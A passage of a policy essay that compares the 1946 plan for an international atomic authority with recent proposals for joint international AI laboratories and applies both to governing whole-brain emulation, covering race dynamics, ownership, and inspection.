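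The claim about plutonium fared worst. According to Nuclear Policy 101, some of the scientists who advised the consultants already knew of bomb designs, such as hollow cores, that might overcome the early-ignition problem, and tests in the late 1940s proved those designs. In 1962 the United States exploded a device underground in Nevada made with reactor-grade plutonium, the kind that power reactors produce. According to the Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*, the yield was less than 20 kilotons, and the government declassified the fact that such plutonium could make an explosive in July 1977. DeVolpi is not convinced, because the exact yield is still secret and, he argues, no military would put poor plutonium in its arsenal. That may well be true of a government that has something better, but it is less reassuring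 about one whose only plutonium comes from licensed reactors.

The claim about uranium has held up better, since a state still cannot make a bomb from low-enriched uranium without enriching it further. But if reactor plutonium was not safe, the authority would have had to own many of the reactors that the consultants wanted to license, which would have brought it much closer to the complete monopoly they thought nobody would tolerate. The founders of an emulation authority could make a similar mistake by releasing templates with some skills or memories removed. Nobody knows how to remove them, and a laboratory with many copies to experiment on might learn to restore them.

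### The transition problem

In 1946 the United States had the bombs, the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the people who knew how to run them. Once the plan was fully carried out, the United States would have had no special position. The transition would have taken years, during which some governments would have had to give things up before others did.

Barnard and colleagues wanted the authority to begin with raw materials. Its geologists would survey the world's uranium and bring the mines under control. It would take over industrial production later, and work on explosives last of all. American secrets would come out on a similar schedule. In a covering letter, Acheson's committee distinguished at least four points at which the United States would disclose information:

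- during the debate at the United Nations, enough theory for other governments to judge the plan;
- when the authority came into existence, most of the remaining science;
- when the authority was ready to start industrial production, the methods it needed;
- at the end, how to build the bomb.

The committee thought the earliest disclosures might save a capable rival as much as one year of a five-year programme. It also stressed that the plan allowed the United States to keep making bombs when the authority opened. The United States would have to stop "at some stage", but it would choose when, with its own security in mind.

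The consultants assured American readers that if the scheme collapsed halfway, the United States would still be in a favourable position, because many of the plants would be on its soil. A Soviet official could read the same passage and conclude that his government would have let in foreign surveyors and handed over its uranium while the Americans kept their bombs. The consultants treated the timetable as a question for diplomats, one that affected whether governments would accept the plan but not whether it would work. This separation seems too neat, because the plan could have controlled little if the Soviet Union refused to join. They did recognise part of this danger, and warned that if the United States released its information too cautiously, the authority might never begin to operate.

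No government has a human emulation yet, so governments that founded the authority now would have little to hand over. If they waited until one country had an emulation, they would face a worse version of the 1946 problem, because inspectors can check that a reactor has changed hands but have no good way to confirm that a government has deleted every copy of a file.

### The Baruch Plan and its failure

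President Truman asked Bernard Baruch, a financier active in politics, to turn the report into a formal proposal. Baruch presented it to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He kept the authority and its monopoly but added penalties, fixed in advance, that the Security Council could impose by majority vote, with no veto. The Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb, wanted the Americans to give up their weapons before anyone discussed controls, and in December it declined to endorse the plan.

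The talks continued, but nobody pressed the plan seriously after 1947. The first Soviet test, in 1949, ended any real chance of a central authority, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*. The United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957. Today's rules let states enrich uranium and separate plutonium, and rely on inspectors to check how they use the material. The consultants had called such a system hopeless. They were probably too pessimistic, since only nine states have nuclear weapons eighty years later, although alliances and the cost of a bomb programme also helped to keep the number down.

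Historians disagree about how sincere the American offer was. The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* calls the offer an "early, serious attempt" at control. David Painter and Melvyn Leffler have questioned whether it was a genuine effort to cooperate. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), which reviews the years from 1944 to 1951, takes a position between these two. It finds that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical" (abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, 2023).

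They also disagree about whether another version could have succeeded. The consultants' original plan was less threatening than Baruch's because it relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. It therefore depended on American and Soviet cooperation, according to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory. The lecture from Nuclear Policy 101 puts much of the blame on American demands for early inspection and an end to the veto, and suggests that Moscow might have considered a gentler proposal more seriously. It traces those demands to a belief that whoever struck first with atomic bombs would always win. The economist Jacob Viner had disputed this as early as November 1945. If a country could protect enough of its own bombs to strike back, an attacker might not dare to begin, and Washington could safely have asked for less. The lecture also says that Stalin might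 never have accepted limits on his chance of getting a bomb.

Dropping Baruch's penalties and voting rule would have removed some Soviet objections, but it would not have changed the order of the steps, which was already in the consultants' report. To change that order, the United States would have had to stop making bombs, or give them up, before it knew what other countries were doing. The consultants had left the timetable open, so American diplomats could in principle have offered this, but Congress probably would not have let them. Bertrand Russell, who had welcomed the plan at first, later complained that Congress had insisted on clauses it knew the Russians would refuse. Moscow might have considered a milder proposal for longer, but there is little reason to think Stalin would have signed it.

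## Proposals for a joint international AI laboratory

No government has revived the Atomic Development Authority, but several recent proposals would have states develop advanced AI together, and some would give the joint body a near monopoly. These proposals are closer to an emulation project than CERN or ITER is, because the main product of an AI laboratory is a file that can be copied. The file contains the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. The designers of a joint AI laboratory therefore have to decide who may hold the file, a decision the founders of CERN never had to make about an accelerator.

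These proposals are usually called "CERN for AI", but people use the term for very different things. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) applies it to ICAIN, a decentralised network whose partners pool computing power, data and staff. Chatham House has discussed a CERN-like body that would broker researchers' access to the leading companies' models. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wondered in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* whether to stop using the term. He pointed out that such a project might replace the existing companies or work alongside them, and might handle commercial profits in many ways, and that these choices could lead to very different outcomes.

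### Laboratories that would compete with the companies

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, is one of the most detailed plans. It proposes a European institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI that would study how to make models reliable, train large ones, apply them to social problems and develop hardware. Outside teams would do part of the work under programme directors who would have a lot of freedom, as at the American research agency ARPA. In-house teams would do the work that needs close collaboration and tight security.

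*CERN for AI*, an earlier report by the think tank International Center for Future Generations, estimates that the institution would cost €30 to €35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. This is a large sum for a research body, but American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. AI chips last about four years, so the members would also have to pay for new ones soon after the first budget ran out. The EU, national governments and private partners would provide most of the money at the start. The institution might raise more later by selling licences and renting out spare computers.

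The plan's legal form is a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer it to a new treaty organisation mainly because it is quicker to set up. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed. A Joint Undertaking can also take private money, admit countries outside the EU and pay competitive salaries. But EuroHPC hired slowly. EU auditors found that it had recruited only 21 additional staff, for a total of 36, which EuroHPC blamed on a shortage of administrators and the difficulty of finding specialists.

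Member countries would control the institution through a board with one representative from each country and perhaps a tie-breaking seat for the European Commission. Each country's voting power would depend partly on how much it had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would appoint the executive director and approve the release of important models but stay out of daily management. Companies could advise the board but not vote.

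Membership would have two levels. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models, while partial members would pay less and work only on less sensitive research and products that run in the cloud. The founders would be EU and other European Economic Area countries, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The board could suspend a member's votes, restrict its access or expel it for passing technology to outsiders. Expulsion would stop a country from getting new models but do little about files it had already copied.

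The proposal's most useful idea may be its "Responsible Governance Plan". Under this plan, new safeguards, such as stricter vetting of staff or more central control, would apply when the institution's models passed given levels of capability. Petropoulos and colleagues want the members to agree on these triggers and safeguards in advance, because they expect great pressure when such changes are due.

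*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues), a November 2025 memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers a wider group of countries. These "bridge powers" have some good researchers and computing power, but not enough of either to keep up with the United States and China alone. By the memo's figures, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. A bridge power can buy foreign models and risk being cut off, or go without them and fall behind. Abecassis and colleagues think that only a partnership would avoid both problems at a tolerable cost.

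The partnership would have a few core sites and link computers in several member countries. Members could contribute money, equipment, data or people, and would share the benefits through licences. Because AI companies rely on trade secrets more than patents, the agreement would have to cover secrets that the partners develop together. The memo gives no total budget, but it projects that by 2028 the largest single training run (the computation that produces a model's weights) would cost $6.6 billion, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and the largest computer cluster $20.6 billion. It warns of unreliable data behind both projections, and notes that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs to cost $5 to $10 billion as early as 2026.

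Abecassis and colleagues are probably too hopeful about recruiting staff. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who grew up elsewhere and now work for American companies at American salaries, and the partnership would have to persuade them to come home. Even if the partnership fell short, its members would gain better computers, data and expertise. Public AI (2025) makes a similar case for an "Airbus for AI", a public-private laboratory for middle powers. These laboratories are meant to give their members a share of the technology rather than to slow it down, and none of them would stop anyone else from building AI.

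### A laboratory with a monopoly

The proposed Multinational AGI Consortium would have one central facility, with a moratorium on all advanced AI development elsewhere. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work that people do. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* argues that AI systems might improve rapidly during training, so testing them only once they are finished could be too late. Supervisors would have to watch each system as it trained and be able to abort the run if dangerous abilities appeared, which they could do reliably only if all such training happened in one place.

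This is exclusive ownership, and the argument for it resembles the one from 1946. Any large training run outside the facility would be a violation, whatever its purpose. But AI chips are harder to track than uranium mines, because they have many lawful uses and sit in ordinary data centres. Even with a monopoly, inspectors would need access to those data centres to enforce the moratorium.

*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, treats the laboratory as a place of containment. It compares the laboratory with a purely American "AGI Manhattan Project" and takes Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, as a source of operating rules. It also covers how to prevent leaks and how the laboratory should respond if advanced AI threatened global security. Biosafety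 laboratories are a good model for keeping something dangerous inside a building, but they are less helpful on ownership because many governments run their own.

Choosing the members is at least as difficult as choosing the rules. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the United States and China should back one laboratory together, because they regard the race between the two countries as the main danger. A project led by the United Nations would also be more likely to include China and would have more legitimacy. But Forethought, a research organisation that favours a smaller group led by the United States, worries that members of a UN project might have to make larger concessions to authoritarian governments and that a split in the Security Council could paralyse it.

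### How Intelsat worked

Forethought's model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to its paper *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Intelsat began as a Cold War project. The Soviet Union led the space race in the early 1960s, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites and wanted a quick success that would impress developing countries. The alternative was probably a private monopoly run by AT&T, which had more reason to serve the busy routes between America and Europe.

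In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to set up a global satellite communications system with other countries. Telecommunications carriers held half its shares and the public held the other half. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements that founded Intelsat. Members put up capital and paid for the service they used, and in return they got a share of the profits and free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. COMSAT managed the network and ordered satellites from other companies. A member's firms could expect contracts in proportion to the member's investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive. This made Intelsat less useful for training members' industries than ITER, whose members build parts of the reactor at home.

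Each member's votes depended on its use of the system, which the members at first estimated from international telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent however many countries joined.

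Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, such as budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

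Intelsat's first satellite went up in April 1965, and its network covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The members then renegotiated, as the interim agreements required. From 1973, new terms capped the American vote at 40 percent, began moving management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself and made it easier to set up regional networks. National satellites, regional systems and fibre-optic cables gradually took Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

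### Why Forethought prefers Intelsat

Forethought expects AGI to be mainly a commercial technology, which makes CERN and the Manhattan Project imperfect models for developing it. Intelsat shows that governments can jointly build something with both commercial and strategic value. The United States could have built the satellite network alone, but it expected to gain more by sharing. Only two years passed between the 1962 Act and the agreements, partly because it kept the United Nations and the developing countries out of the talks and postponed the hardest disputes.

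The comparison with Intelsat is weaker on security. Armed forces built their own classified satellites outside Intelsat, so its members never had to share the most sensitive form of the technology. Forethought acknowledges that AGI would matter far more to armies and that the United States might be unwilling to share it, so it proposes limiting full access to a few close allies.

A country that expected its lead in AI to grow would also have less reason to make the bargain the United States made in 1964. Everyone then expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States gave up later influence in exchange for control over the early decisions. But the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories need, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips. This gives some allies more to bargain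 with than Europe had in 1964, although it might also make them hold out for better terms.

### The terms of "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) drafts a treaty based on the precedent. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because of their place in the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, so that China could join more easily later. Other countries, including China, and very large companies could buy in.

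The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. A further 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, half in equal shares and half by population. Later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, which would help pay for successive training runs. Shareholders would vote in proportion to their equity, except for companies, which would have no vote. Every country with more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on the board.

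Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and, in the proposal's summary, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders as well. The draft treaty leaves out the second condition, which would make a considerable difference to the smaller founders. Major decisions include:

- which company should develop the AI, and what values the AI should follow;
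- when to put a model into use or publish its weights;
- whether to hand over rights to private companies;
- whether to exclude an applicant, or to declare that a country is no longer in good standing;
- how to enforce or amend the treaty.

The project would own the models but pay one or more existing companies to build them, with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Half of the computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The founders would share kill switches and split the encrypted model weights among themselves to discourage an American takeover.

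Members would agree not to train any model outside the project using more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetical operations without the project's permission. To get permission, a developer would have to accept checks that the model was not learning to automate AI research to any significant degree. The "ban" on outside training is closer to a licensing system, and the project could move the limit as methods improved. A companion note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) gives the reasoning that a project should restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, and encourage helpful ones such as forecasting. The note describes it as uncertain whether developers can separate abilities in this way, and the 1946 consultants had trouble drawing a similar line for reactor fuel.

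Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they had neither trained models above the limit without permission nor attacked members. They would get a share of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would cut countries not in good standing out of all AI-related trade. These arrangements would be temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

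Forethought is tentative about the plan, says the details are almost certainly wrong, and does not intend to develop most of the work further. Its main worries are bureaucracy, the concentration of power and the novelty of such a regime. The plan would give allies a say in only a few important matters, which would make the United States more likely to agree to it. But an ally that lost a dispute over an ordinary decision could do little about it.

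| Proposal | Purpose | Members | Money | Control | May others build advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European "CERN for AI" | Trustworthy AI and European industry | EU and EEA countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | €30–35 billion over three years | Board of member countries, with partly weighted votes | Yes |
| Bridge-power partnership | Independence from the United States and China | Mid-sized economies | No total; largest cluster projected at $20.6 billion by 2028 | Member oversight, with independent managers | Yes |
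| MAGIC | Preventing an AI catastrophe | States that join | Contributions from members | One central facility | No |
| Intelsat for AGI | A monopoly on AGI that no one country fully controls | United States and eight allies, then others | Investment in return for equity | Votes by equity, with 52 percent for the United States | Above the limit, only with permission |

### Open global investment

Nick Bostrom, a co-author of the 2008 emulation roadmap, has proposed a model he calls open global investment, in which one or more companies would develop AGI and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host government would set rules on safety and company management. The model relies on existing company law and stock markets, so it could start much sooner than a treaty organisation. Foreigners who owned shares in the leading company would profit if it succeeded, which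 might make their governments less inclined to race against it or sabotage it.

Foreign shareholders would share in the profits, but the host government would have far more influence over the company. It might restrict exports, demand access to the models or stop the company from selling them. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, the United States halted the release of a model by Anthropic shortly before the G7 summit of 2026. Foreign investors would have had no vote on that decision.

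Forethought objects to private development in general on different grounds, arguing that competing companies have less time to deal with risks than a single project would and that governments could probably protect the model weights better. It concedes that a single project might innovate less and would concentrate power more. The two plans overlap, since Intelsat for AGI would sell equity to foreign companies and hire private developers. Bostrom's plan is easier to start, while Forethought's gives the allies formal rights over the most important decisions, but only for as long as the host government respects the treaty.

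### Inspection first

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that joint laboratories should not be a priority. It claims that the versions governments might agree to would do little for safety, and that those that would help, such as a pause followed by a merger of all the companies, are unlikely to happen. It recommends a treaty that sets red lines now, followed by a body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify compliance. The argument assumes that the main obstacle to AI safety is a lack of enforcement and political will, and that more research would help less than addressing these.

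People who want a joint laboratory tend to dispute that assumption. Petropoulos and colleagues describe making advanced AI safe as "uncharted scientific territory", and inspectors cannot check that a developer has used a safety method that nobody has invented. The history also only partly supports the argument. Governments founded the Agency in 1957 and opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968, although the Agency's full inspections under the treaty came later.

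The argument is stronger against the European and bridge-power plans, which do not limit what other countries may build, than against a laboratory with a monopoly, which would need its own red lines and inspectors. The two approaches can also work together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines an inspection agency and a non-proliferation treaty with a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies.

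A treaty could also restrict AI development without creating a joint laboratory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while letting people keep the safe applications they already have. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want development to resume only when it no longer carries catastrophic risks. Joint ownership would not remove the danger if the danger lies in building the technology at all. However, a treaty without a laboratory leaves open who will own the technology if some governments build it anyway.

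### What governments have done

Governments have mostly chosen less ambitious measures. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has called for a CERN for AI, and the Commission has announced RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. Centre for Future Generations' *RAISE the bar* argues that RAISE could become the research hub of the think tank's larger plan if the Commission designs it well. Science|Business' opinion piece *The European Commission is playing with words* compares the Commission's initiatives unfavourably with the original CERN, which rests on a binding treaty between governments. In late 2025, Abecassis and colleagues counted more than €20 billion in EU commitments to computing, including plans for five gigafactories with at least 100,000 AI chips each. These would supply much of the equipment for a joint laboratory, but governments would still have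 to agree on who would own its models.

At the G7 summit in France in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to protect against the risks of AI. BetaKit reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead one. China has pursued a broader forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) still describes it as an emerging institution.

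The United States and China have also begun to talk directly about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange is due by November. IFP, an American think tank, had urged the US government to use its talks with China to write joint guidelines for rapid advances in AI and to prepare ways of verifying them, which would be a step towards a treaty with inspection. The announcement does not include a joint laboratory or a shared model.

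### Features that would carry over to emulation

The two levels of membership in the European plan would suit an emulation authority well. Many countries could help map fly and mouse brains, while only full members worked with human scans. Triggers agreed in advance would be even more useful, because the founders could write the switch from open to restricted results into the treaty. They would have to define the trigger carefully, since people may disagree about whether a model emulates a brain. A completed scan of a whole human brain is easier to recognise than a successful emulation, and it would come earlier.

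A limit on computing would work poorly for brain emulation. On the estimates given earlier, one human emulation could run for between 90 and 1,200 years before reaching Forethought's limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Even at the high estimate of computing needs, about ninety copies would have to run for a year to reach it. A more detailed model would reach the limit sooner, but a limit low enough to cover a single simple emulation would also cover much ordinary computing. It might be better to limit how much tissue from one human brain a laboratory may image in enough detail to see synapses. Regulators could set that limit far above the sample sizes used in present research and still far below a whole brain.

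Intelsat's interim agreements also look worth copying, because nobody knows yet how valuable emulation will be or who will lead in it. For the same reason, the founders of an emulation authority would not have to start by giving one country a 52 percent share, a figure Forethought chose to reflect American dominance in AI. If governments negotiated before anyone had emulated a human brain, they could base votes on what each was willing to contribute.

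Contracting out the work would be harder for an emulation authority. COMSAT could order satellites from established manufacturers, and Intelsat for AGI could hire companies that already train large models. Nobody sells whole-brain scans, so the authority would have to develop much of the expertise itself. Like the AI plans, it could still sell access to the results while keeping the files. But a template comes from a particular person, so the authority would need clauses covering that person's consent and interests, which the makers of satellites and AI models have never had to write.

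## The argument for a joint emulation authority and the objections to it

The case for giving emulation to an international body, rather than leaving it to whichever company or government gets there first, rests on five premises:

1. The first to have working human emulations could gain a large lead over everyone else.
2. Rivals who expected this would race, and would cut safety to win.
3. Owning the technology together would weaken their motive to race.
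4. Governments could mark off the dangerous part of the work and notice anyone who did it outside the authority.
5. The authority would not misuse its own power.

The argument needs all five premises. If the first project to succeed would gain only a small lead, there is little reason to race, and if nobody can detect a rival project, the members will soon want secret projects of their own.

### The lead from copied workers

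*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes how an owner could profit from copying a skilled worker. The owner would save the emulation's state at regular intervals and choose the one in which the worker was most alert. For each short task, the owner would run a copy from that state, then delete it and use the computer for the next fresh copy. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. The owner could gain more by training thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keeping the best as templates for the next round and deleting the rest.

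Few people would agree to so many deletions of themselves. Shulman expects the work to go to those who would. He calls a group of related emulations that will sacrifice themselves for common aims a superorganism. Drawing on the economist Robin Hanson's growth models, he suggests that an economy of emulations might double every few weeks or less. A country with a real advantage in productivity could then soon hold most of the world's economic and military power, and might be able to disarm the others. It might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines a first strike that destroys the enemy, but the enemy's retaliation kills 90 percent of the attacker's population. A superorganism could accept those losses because it could replace the lost copies from storage.

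Hanson doubts much of this in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He points out that people are closely loyal within a team or a firm but much less so across a nation, so shared values are probably harder to maintain at large scale. Copies that specialised in different jobs would also learn things that nobody could merge back into one mind, and an owner who kept returning to a single saved state would lose those improvements. Ordinary contracts could also provide most of the gains Shulman wants, since an emulation could agree before copying that each copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its computer.

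These objections are stronger against the claim that a superorganism would take over the world than against the claim that a country could gain a large lead. Hanson accepts that all the workers in a trade might be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and a country that had such workers first would still be ahead.

Running costs are a bigger problem for the premise. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, estimates that one emulation running at up to five times human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (a common AI chip) and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The estimates were made with extensive use of an AI system, but they roughly agree with the memory requirements given earlier. At these prices, a thousand copies would cost $175 billion to $700 billion a year and, even if they never slept, would do the work of only about 20,000 employees.

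By the memo's estimate, an emulation would cost tens to hundreds of times as much as a person for the same amount of thinking. The first owner would therefore have only a handful of emulations, and would gain the lead that Shulman describes only as computing got cheaper. Other governments would probably have time to respond, unless the first few emulations were copies of people who could speed up the research themselves.

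### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to develop AI, which it says also applies to other races with a large prize for finishing first. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

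Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes its own project riskier by *ε*, but this matters only if it wins, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), which makes the chance of disaster 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero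 if *µ* is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. A higher *µ* makes it safer, because a team gains little by cutting safety when skill decides most of the outcome.

The result depends on what the teams know about one another's capabilities. Weaker teams take more risks if each team knows only its own capability. If all capabilities are known, the leading team wins but can take only as many precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows. The table gives the chance of disaster from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with *µ* = 2, so the gap between the best and worst possible teams counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

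| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Extra teams sometimes reduce the risk. When teams know only their own capability and *µ* is high, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five.

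The percentages are illustrative, since nobody can measure *µ* or *e* for a real race. The model also doesn't specify the disaster. For emulation, cutting safety might mean running a human template before anyone had properly tested the method on mice. According to the 2026 memo, mistakes in how an emulation learns would probably resemble the effects of long-term drug use, leaving a recognisable person with altered emotions and personality. A team in a hurry might copy such a mind before noticing anything wrong. The model also omits harm to the emulation itself. A faulty emulation might suffer without any loss to its owner, so teams might neglect this kind of safety even if they had no rivals.

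### Whether joint ownership would slow the race

In the model, joint ownership could help by merging teams and by lowering enmity, since a government that owns part of the winning project has less to fear from losing. Armstrong and colleagues recommend joint projects for both reasons. For five teams that know one another's capabilities, halving enmity cuts the risk from 67 to 45 percent.

The gain depends heavily on who joins. Suppose five countries with moderate enmity form two blocs that are fully hostile to each other. The risk then falls only from 45 to 42 percent, because the extra hostility cancels most of the benefit of having fewer teams. An authority of the United States and its allies, without China, might have this effect.

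Members would also learn more about one another's progress. Emulation research today is fairly close to the case in which nobody knows anyone's capability, because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. In the table, two hostile teams without that knowledge run no risk, while two less hostile teams that know everything run a risk of 23 percent. An authority that opened its members' laboratories to each other without merging their work could therefore do harm. *AI race* points out that secrecy could also do harm, because governments that believed ignorance was safer might hide their work and find it harder to trust one another. A full merger avoids the problem, since a single team has nobody to race against, but CERN and ITER both leave their members free to run national programmes.

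Another reason for common control does not depend on who finishes first. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) notes that a population of freely copied minds could double in days or less, far faster than any economy could grow, until most of them earned barely enough to keep running. In one of his scenarios, minds that give up humour, love and play for constant work outcompete the rest. In another, minds hand over so many functions to specialised modules that nothing conscious remains. Bostrom predicts neither outcome, but he argues that if competition is leading towards either one, only a world order with a single decision-making power at the top could prevent it.

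An authority that held every human template could limit the number of copies, which is a much smaller power than Bostrom has in mind. It would still need almost every country to join. Shulman warns that a country with looser rules might outgrow the others so quickly that they abandoned their stricter rules.

### Looking for the equivalent of a uranium mine

The 1946 planners could treat any uranium mine outside their authority as a violation, whatever its purpose. The closest equivalent in an emulation project is a plant for scanning human brains. The memo estimates that expansion microscopy could scan a human brain in one year with about 16,000 microscopes, 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory staff and $1 to $2 billion of microscope parts. Including the people who build the microscopes, the workforce would peak at 1,500 to 4,000, about as many as in one large factory. Doing the same with electron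 microscopes would cost around $100 billion.

A government could make the work less conspicuous by spreading it over ten years, which would require only 1,600 microscopes. Technicians have to cut up the brain anyway, so they could perhaps send the pieces to a hundred hospitals and universities with 16 microscopes each. The fast microscopes described in the memo cost $175,000 to $250,000 and have many legitimate uses. Inspectors might do better to watch the suppliers, because nobody makes these microscopes in such numbers today, and a buyer who wanted parts for thousands of them would probably attract attention. Better technique could shrink a scanning plant, which makes it more like a uranium enrichment plant than a mine.

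The computers needed for emulation are easy to find, but inspectors could not tell from outside whether they were running an emulation or another large program. By the memo's figures, each of the EU's planned gigafactories could run between two and ten emulations. The need for computers still limits what a thief could do with a stolen template. A government could probably run two or three copies unnoticed, but a thousand would need 10 to 40 million chips, which nobody could hide.

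Research methods are the hardest to notice. A laboratory might study how neurons change with experience by growing them in dishes, stimulating them and taking them apart at set times to read their molecular state. The memo puts the cost of a million such measurements at about $100 million, and of a hundred million at $5 to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many an emulation would require. A project with a million measurements would look like ordinary cell biology. The researchers themselves may be easier to notice, because the field is so small that colleagues would surely wonder why a few dozen people had stopped publishing.

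None of these is as distinctive as a uranium mine. A rule against scanning large amounts of human brain tissue could still work fairly well until somebody completed a whole scan. After that, an authority might notice a large workforce of illegal copies, but not a small group.

### Trusting the authority

The authority planned in 1946 would have held dangerous materials, but an emulation authority would also hold workers, who could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Shulman describes a government that tests copies of one emulation until it is sure of their loyalty, then makes billions of them to fill its army, civil service and police. Each copy would work briefly before a fresh one from the same file replaced it, so none would have time to change its mind. There could be one official for every citizen. Shulman notes that such a force could uphold a democratic constitution or keep a dictatorship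 in power permanently. He also thinks emulations could help rival states inspect one another.

Hanson's doubts are not very reassuring. A police force of identical copies might learn slowly and do most jobs worse than specialists would, but a dictator might gladly accept this in return for obedience. The running costs are more reassuring, because nobody could afford an officer for every citizen while each officer needed at least 10,000 chips.

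Joint ownership also gives some protection, because governments that distrust each other are unlikely to approve an army of copies. They might agree more readily to let each member use emulations against its own dissidents, or to use them together against a country outside the authority. The charter would therefore have to forbid some uses even if every member agreed to them.

### Whether open development would be safer

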